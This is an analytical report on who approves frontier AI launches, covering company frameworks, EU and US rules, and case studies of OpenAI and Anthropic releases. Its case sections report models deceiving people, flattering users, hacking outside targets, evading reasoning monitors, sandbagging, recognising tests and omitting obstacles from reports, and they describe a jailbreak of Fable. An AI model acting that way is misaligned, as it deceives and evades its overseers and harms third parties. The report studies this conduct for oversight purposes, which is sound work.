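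The phrase "major role" is the weak point, because the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy. One of the two people who would lose sole control of the decision therefore helps determine whether they lose it. A better rule would require both bodies' approval whenever a Risk Report uses a marginal-risk argument at all.

Anthropic can be more cautious than its rules require. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

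### The problem with marginal risk

Marginal risk is worth considering. If an attacker can already use an equally capable model from another company, withholding a new one protects few people and deprives honest users of its benefits.

However, every developer can make this argument at the same time. Suppose three companies each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Each can truthfully argue that if it alone withdrew its model, an attacker could still use the other two. All three therefore keep their models on sale and together create the whole risk, even though each adds almost nothing to it.

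The argument shouldn't work for the first company to launch, since there is nothing yet to compare its model with. Anthropic's second version weakened that limit by counting competitors that were only on track to pass a threshold. If two companies each expect the other to launch soon, both can use that expectation to justify launching.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta's threshold also depends on a comparison with competitors, because the company commits to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

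Anthropic's current rules at least make the argument harder to use. Besides getting the two approvals, the company must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The comparison will often be rough, because competitors don't reveal everything about their unreleased models.

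### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

These four companies' frameworks give less detail about who can refuse a launch. Google DeepMind links its capability thresholds to security levels from the research organisation RAND, which gives staff a recognised standard to meet. But the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could stop a launch independently of the executives. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it.

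Microsoft more clearly assigns responsibility for managing these risks, giving it to designated senior executives. Its internal auditors also have some role, but the framework doesn't specify whether they examine the risks themselves or only check whether staff followed the procedure. Meta's framework describes in unusual detail the catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent, but it gives the board no power over deployment decisions.

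xAI has the weakest rules of the four. The Future of Life Institute found no defined decision-maker and no procedure that connects crossing a threshold to a launch decision. The company "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", so it has promised very little. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version omitted them.

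### How the frameworks score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the research group SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

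| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Go/no-go protocol | Commitment to halt if safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | At least 50% | 25% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 25% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 50% |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 percent for their go/no-go protocols, the best result for any part of their decision-making. Yet none scored above 10 percent for setting measurable thresholds that safeguards against misuse must meet, such as fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeding. The companies explain how they will decide, but an outsider can't tell which test result would lead to a no-go decision.

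Developers have reasons to avoid numerical limits. Anthropic dropped its fixed tests in 2024 because its most accurate ones changed so often, and it says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. A jailbreak rate also depends on how skilled the attackers are and how long they try. But a developer could set a limit for one named test and a fixed amount of attacker effort, then revise it publicly when the test is no longer useful. Without a limit, nobody can work out how much testing a launch needs. More precision is possible for security, where Google DeepMind scored 50 percent for measurable thresholds because it uses RAND's levels.

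The scores have limits. SaferAI chose an ambitious standard, so low marks were likely. It assessed what the documents promise rather than what the companies do, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. xAI got credit for its commitments even though it had released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised. The scoring also involved judgment, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

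Several frameworks have also changed. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its scores don't reflect the loss of the implied pause or the new Risk Reports. For OpenAI, it scored the Preparedness Framework, not the newer governance framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published updates by June 2026. Some of these may predate the study, because the index lists harmful manipulation among the additions and the study had already credited Google DeepMind with covering it.

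### Should leadership be able to overrule its safety advisers?

The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to OpenAI in summer 2026 was to remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. Executives are responsible for revenue and launch dates, and they see competitors' releases every week. If they can override the group's advice, it may protect the public only when following it has little effect on revenue or the launch schedule. NASA doesn't let a project manager waive a technical requirement alone, for much the same reason.

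There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision to leadership. Somebody has to weigh the danger of a launch against the harm of delay. Advisers whose only job is to look for danger may refuse too often, because people will blame them for a disaster but hardly ever for delaying a useful model by six months. Leadership also controls the money for repairs, which the US government's 1983 guideline required of approvers. Giving the advisers a veto might also put them under much more pressure to agree, and if leadership chose them, it would have a reason to pick people who seldom object.

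These arguments support letting someone overrule the advisers, but not necessarily the executive who wants the launch. OpenAI could treat an override as a waiver, which would require leadership to write down its reasons, attach the group's objection and get the board committee's approval before releasing the model. The board can already reverse a decision, so the main change would be the timing. The same rule should apply when leadership decides without consulting the group, since otherwise it could avoid an objection by not asking. Leadership should not need the committee's approval to withdraw a model or tighten its safeguards.

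This would work only if the directors had enough time and technical knowledge to question both sides. It would also slow some launches, but only those that the company's safety advisers opposed or never reviewed.

Anthropic makes its safety officer an approver, which avoids part of the problem and is formally stronger than OpenAI's advisory group. But one employee may find it harder than a committee would to refuse the chief executive. An officer who has approved a launch is also badly placed to criticise it later, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found it unclear whether the officer's job is to make decisions or to challenge them.

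It would help if companies published how often advisers objected and how often leadership overruled them. A record of no overrides could mean that executives respect the advice, or that advisers have stopped giving advice that executives would reject.

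## What do laws and official rules require before an AI system goes live?

In most cases, no outside authority has to approve an AI system before launch. Laws and official rules more often specify what an organisation must do before it decides for itself whether to launch, and some let a regulator intervene afterwards.

| Rule | What must exist before launch | Who may refuse | Limited or conditional launch |
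|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for the most advanced models | A finding that the risks are acceptable, and a report to the regulator | The developer, though the regulator can intervene | Yes, for example to vetted users only |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (from December 2027) | An assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements | The supplier, or an outside body for some products | Temporary permission in exceptional cases |
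| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for large frontier developers | A published safety framework and a report on the model | The developer | No specific rule |
| US Executive Order 14409, for models with advanced hacking abilities | Nothing compulsory | The developer | Voluntary early access for the government and trusted partners |
| US memorandum M-25-21, for federal agencies | Testing and an impact assessment for high-impact uses | The agency | Limited pilots, and written waivers |
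| Australia's technical standard, for government agencies | Readiness checks and a phased roll-out | The agency | A phased launch is compulsory |

### The EU's rules for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and prove it another way.

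That chapter, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains a go/no-go rule under which a developer may proceed only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so it also applies to a model that only the company's own staff use.

To decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, the developer defines measurable tiers for each main risk, based on what a model can do, and includes at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It explains how it will use the tiers, and adds a safety margin because tests may underestimate the model and users may get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. It must also improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

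The Code's weakness is that developers set their own tiers, so two companies could both follow it while accepting quite different risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) suggests a cyberattack tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the framework's imaginary developer must check the identity of anyone who uses its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that its suggested safeguards may not be sufficient, and the Code doesn't prescribe this tier or any other.

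The developer must also write a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models. The report justifies the decision to proceed, describes how the developer made it, and lists foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can examine the model's responses as well as its scores.

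The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore first see the evidence when customers are already using the model. The rule is stricter for later, deliberate changes that would seriously undermine the original justification. The company must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing such a change.

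The Code allows staged releases. It suggests starting with vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, and keeping the weights private at first.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the office can demand documents, evaluate models itself and require safeguards. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission says fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global annual turnover, but the office prefers to start with technical discussions.

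According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company under scrutiny can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the European Commission can make them legally binding. The result can be close to an enforceable conditional approval, because the company could not drop a binding commitment on its own, whereas it can rewrite its own safety framework at any time.

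Enforcement also requires people who understand the models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier AI developments, because the staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

### High-risk uses in the EU

The insurer's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the AI Act, but a system that set the price of someone's life or health insurance would be. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to assess it before sale against requirements that include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For most uses the Act lists, the supplier can do the assessment itself. An authority can allow a system into use before the assessment is complete, but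 only temporarily and for exceptional reasons, such as protecting life.

These duties do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The same amendment banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026. The ban is a blocking criterion that no executive can waive.

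### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches. The law doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or give any official the power to refuse a launch.

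The law does penalise a developer for breaking its own published framework. This makes a clear promise more valuable to the public, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. If a developer commits to holding back any model with a jailbreak rate above 1 percent, anyone can check whether it kept that commitment. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to take "appropriate measures".

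New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The final version requires a developer to explain its decision to deploy a model but does not prohibit deployment because of that risk.

Federal law may displace both. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* mentions a December 2025 presidential order on overriding state AI laws. OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy the main state requirements into federal law and then override the states on frontier safety. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that if Congress cancelled the state laws before federal evaluators had working methods, neither system would protect anyone in the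 meantime.

### Government agencies that use AI

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires federal agencies to test each "high-impact" AI system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment.

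An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must reassess waivers every year and publish a summary of them. It can also run small, time-limited pilots without meeting all the requirements.

Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the required practices, and under the memorandum they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The 2021 deadline for event logging, which the federal personnel office missed, carried no such consequence. But each agency decides for itself whether a use is high-impact and whether it complies, so the rule depends heavily on officials being willing to switch off their own systems.

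Australia's standard for government agencies is more detailed. The Digital Transformation Agency lists 148 criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended. Agencies must test for safety, check readiness and launch in phases. Adversarial testing, in which testers try to break a system's security and privacy protections, is only recommended, as is a mechanism for returning to the last stable version after a failure.

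An agency could therefore launch something like the refund agent and meet every required criterion without anyone specifically trying to make it leak data, which is how the insurer's testers found the flaw. A phased launch is also much less useful if nobody has planned how to reverse it. The standard does require a plan to keep critical systems running during disruptions, which may cover part of what a reversal needs. The list of criteria doesn't name an official who can refuse a launch.

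### How the US government stopped Fable and Mythos

At the start of June 2026, US policy was that government review of new models should be voluntary. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities, under which developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or advance clearance for new models.

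Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company says the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. It also says it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

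The order followed a report from Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to other models, and all of them could do it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

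This marginal-risk argument came from a company with an obvious interest in the answer, but it had outside support. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models didn't also present, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A senior administration official, however, blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Even if the vulnerabilities were minor, a government might reasonably worry about a company that responded badly to a warning, but that concern is separate from the danger of the model itself.

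On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

In a letter lifting the controls, seen by Reuters, the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and to report malicious activity, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report reprinted in The Jerusalem Post. The department could restore the restrictions if the company failed to meet its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*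 (Sobhan, 2026). This was effectively a conditional approval, but the reported conditions had no dates or tests of completion, so it would be hard to show whether Anthropic had met them.

That month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 customers that officials had approved, although it had concluded that the model did not cross its own risk threshold. Few companies would have wanted to refuse the request two weeks after Fable became unavailable, even though it was not an order. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but objected to the government "picking the customers".

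These events show that the US government can stop a release within days, even without a law on AI approvals. They are a poor model for how to do it, because Anthropic could not have tested Fable before launch against a government criterion that nobody had told it about.

### Who should decide?

OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after it did badly in tests of whether it behaved as intended. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, published in Transformer, Jackson (2026) praises the decision but argues that it should not have been left to OpenAI. A company that holds back a model can lose customers immediately, and some of OpenAI's users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Other developers might be less careful, particularly those trying to catch up. Jackson also questions OpenAI's record, citing its failure to stop its agents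 from targeting outside organisations.

The cancellation is some evidence against this view, since OpenAI gave up a launch at a commercially bad time. But one good decision doesn't show that every developer will always decide well, and a single bad release could cause serious harm.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes compulsory testing for models above a certain amount of computing power. A government agency or an authorised private organisation would test for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. This power would cover only those four areas and would include protections against political favouritism.

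Amodei published this two days before the government suspended his company's newest models. After the suspension, Anthropic still called for binding rules, but wanted a lasting and transparent process that applied equally to all frontier developers.

Amodei takes the case against such a regulator seriously. Officials often know too little about a technology to regulate it well, and its effects may be hard to predict until it is too late to control them easily. For these reasons, Anthropic at first supported only disclosure laws. Amodei now thinks the hacking abilities of recent models have made the danger definite enough to justify more than disclosure.

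#### Delay and capacity

Another objection is delay. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a lobbying firm, reports that a draft of the June order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allowed 30. Waiting also carries a safety risk, because security teams could otherwise use the new model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

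How long a review takes depends on how many people are available to do it. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and each evaluation takes 30 days. That makes 30 evaluations a year, but an agency with two teams could complete only about 24. The other six models would have to wait or launch without a finished evaluation.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal law would leave the launch decision to developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release. It could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, and could launch without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline.

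#### An evaluator who cannot block

Khan argues that this arrangement would work as a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure requirement, not really as a gate, and that it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Disclosure and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for many harms, but a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. Khan suggests that a missed deadline could lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could also do the testing themselves instead of waiting for a new industry of private assessors.

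An evaluator without a veto would still be useful, because a developer would find it harder to ignore a serious warning that customers, journalists and its own directors could read, and that a court could later use as evidence. Withholding the veto also avoids giving one government office control over which models people may use. The Fable case makes such control a practical concern, because the government acted without giving Anthropic its detailed reasons and already had a hostile relationship with the company.

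But the case also weakens the argument against an official veto, since the government turned out to have one already. A law could limit that power to severe risks, require published criteria and written reasons, and let the developer appeal. Such a law would probably be safer for the public and the companies than export controls imposed without warning.

Deciding what the regulator would test is the harder problem. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or AI systems that improve themselves, and even tests for hacking and weapons-related abilities are unsettled. An aircraft regulator can refuse a plane that fails an established test, but for now an AI regulator would often have to rely on the same kind of overall judgment that the companies use, though without their financial interest in the result.

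## What have AI companies done when a launch was in doubt?

The companies' rules leave a lot to judgment, so it helps to look at how the companies have applied them. Seven decisions are known in enough detail to compare, all involving models built by OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Launch | The doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | A joint safety board had not reviewed the model | Microsoft tested it on users anyway |
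| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out significant help with weapons | Anthropic launched it with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It was very good at hacking | OpenAI slowed the release, then launched with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | It deceived people and overstepped its authority more than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI cancelled it |
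| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | It left known obstacles out of its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI launched it |
| Anthropic's next models, November 2026 | The classifiers that block misuse were not good enough | Anthropic delayed the release |

### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Some of the answers came from an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such uses in advance. Nobody had found a fault in the model, but Microsoft began the test before the board had looked at it, and the board approved the test only afterwards.

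The public learned of this in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to The New York Times. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed it after the newspaper published the story. Soon after Bing's chatbot launched publicly in February 2023, it threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. A review before the Indian test might have missed this behaviour, but approval after a test can't protect the people who took part in it.

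### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in automated tests, and people had seemed to like it in a trial that gave some users the new version and others the old one. However, some of the company's expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

OpenAI had no criterion that covered the testers' unease and no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The testers had only an impression, while many of the metrics were good, so the company launched the update. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans and supporting people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the launch the wrong decision.

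The trial could not have ruled out what the testers suspected, because it measured whether users liked the new model, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI had also given new weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor flattery for the same reason. The New York Times later reported that users who got the new version were more likely to come back each day, which would have made the trial's results more attractive to the company.

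OpenAI then promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' judgment. This is hard to apply strictly, because some tester will dislike almost any model, so testers' concerns work better as grounds for a hold. If several experienced testers report the same concern, the company can spend a few days turning it into a specific test, such as whether the model agrees with users who are plainly wrong, and base the launch decision on the result.

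### Claude Opus 4

A month later, Anthropic had to make a launch decision about Claude Opus 4 without being sure whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had reached the company's capability threshold, but it could not rule this out.

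Under the policy of the time, a model past that threshold needed ASL-3 protections, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. Anthropic was unsure whether the model needed those protections, but released it with them on 22 May 2025 as a precaution. It therefore ran safeguards that it might not have needed and that sometimes blocked harmless questions. Anthropic could release the model because the safeguards were ready, and without them the same test results would have been a reason to hold the launch.

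Anthropic also received a warning from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had tested an early version of the model. Apollo advised against releasing that version to the public or to Anthropic's own staff because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic trained the model further before the launch and published Apollo's advice, along with its own view that it had largely fixed the problem. The public rarely gets to read a "no-go" recommendation from an outside evaluator, but readers still had to rely mainly on Anthropic for evidence that the final version was better.

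### GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated took part, but GPT-6 Astra, then still in development, did not. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

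On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model because of such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). By the launch, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met its Critical threshold. The model scored 100 percent on one hacking test, ExploitBench, and 42.4 percent on another, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

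OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even if only staff use it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and protections. The framework also commits OpenAI to halting development at the Critical level. In practice, OpenAI paused work that did not meet its new security rules and resumed that work once it met them. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August.

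OpenAI's leadership was responsible for the launch decision, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first public warning, the company began a staged release. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

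| Safeguards inside OpenAI | Safeguards for public use |
|---|---|
| Encryption and stricter access controls for stored copies of the model | Advanced hacking functions kept for a small group of trusted testers |
| Alignment tests that can block use by staff | Training against jailbreaks, and stricter refusals for users flagged as high-risk |
| A period of restricted use before staff can use the model widely | A staged release |
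| Monitoring whenever the model uses tools, with alerts to people who can stop it | Similar monitoring whenever the model uses tools |

The alignment tests before internal use are an important addition because they move the go/no-go decision earlier, to a point when a model like this can already do harm.

At first, customers could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from writing exploits. Trusted users were to get more advanced functions later. These limits were public, but when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it covertly limited the model's usefulness for AI research, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Researchers called this "secret sabotage", and Anthropic dropped the policy a day after the launch. A hidden limit is a bad launch condition because customers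 may unknowingly rely on deliberately weakened answers.

#### The test results

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra behaved much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests. In one, inspired by the Hugging Face break-in, researchers gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. In the other, a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

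A zero failure rate on one test is weaker evidence than it looks, particularly when the developer based the test on a recent failure that it was also trying to train the model to avoid. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training and to warn that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Astra resisted 99.79 percent of OpenAI's automated prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23 percent, but roughly 1 attack in 480 still worked. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so the insurer can't treat that rate as a forecast. Still, the insurer's rule is that no hidden instruction may trigger a refund, and switching to a better model would not be enough to meet it.

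#### A model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also acknowledged that one of its safeguards had become weaker. A model like Astra writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before it answers, and OpenAI's monitors check this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to underperform on a test, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the monitors.

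In OpenAI's defence, Astra mostly did this when instructed to, and in other tests it broke security restrictions less often than Sol. The company also found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. But good behaviour in tests is less reassuring when a model can hide its reasoning, so OpenAI's disclosure gives outsiders a reason to discount some of the favourable results in the same document. Transformer suggested that Astra might only be pretending to behave well, since it was remarkably good at recognising tests.

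#### What the UK institute found

On 28 September, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published less favourable results. In simulations, Astra carried out a range of unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reports that it invented identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and inserted malicious code into open-source projects.

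Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may have treated the victims as fictional. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's work on such tests, still found the behaviour concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it attacked even targets it described as real.

These results undermine OpenAI's general claim that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authority, though they don't prove that the company's figures were wrong, because the two organisations tested different situations. An approver who saw only the company's tests would have expected fewer unauthorised attacks, but the institute found more. OpenAI did not withdraw the model. The day after the institute's report, it added a section to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

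### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

News that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, came on the same day as the institute's report. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

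GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests on staying within its authorised scope and on reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. These faults are worse together than either is alone, because a customer who leaves an agent to work unsupervised relies on its reports to learn that it has done something it shouldn't.

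Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short of the company's standards. The published explanation suggests a rule that the new model must not be worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI stopped the launch because of the model's general behaviour, as it had promised to do after the GPT-4o episode. Neither result concerned a capability threshold. Such a rule works only if the baseline model is itself acceptable, and the UK institute had just found serious problems with GPT-6 Astra.

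The headline of The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes the decision as a cancellation, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls it a delay. Both are partly right, because OpenAI abandoned that version but planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults. This was a "Recycle" decision in Cooper's Stage-Gate terms.

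#### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

Other models soon followed. OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Mowshowitz (2026) discusses the company's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Area | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
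|---|---|
| Most alignment tests | Similar results, particularly when working as an agent |
| Reporting on its work | More likely to leave out obstacles it knew about |
| Recognising tests | More signs of doing so |
| Monitoring of its reasoning | Better at evading it in some tests |
| Jailbreaks | Less resistant at first, so OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests |
| Automating AI research | First model OpenAI has released at the "High" level |

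GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most measures of behaviour, but worse at reporting obstacles. Poor reporting was also one of the two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The new fault may have been much milder, and leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than lying about an action. But OpenAI's main findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the cancelled model, so they don't show how much of the original problem remained.

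Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with openly admitting the High rating but thinks similar alignment scores are bad news. As models get better at recognising tests, the same score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour. A more capable model can also do more damage when it misbehaves. On this view, a rule that a new version must be no worse than the last should become stricter as models become more capable. It is hard to see a good argument against that, but deciding how much stricter the rule should be is difficult in practice.

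### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on the company's website that it had delayed the public release of its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports his warning that, without matching safeguards, the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

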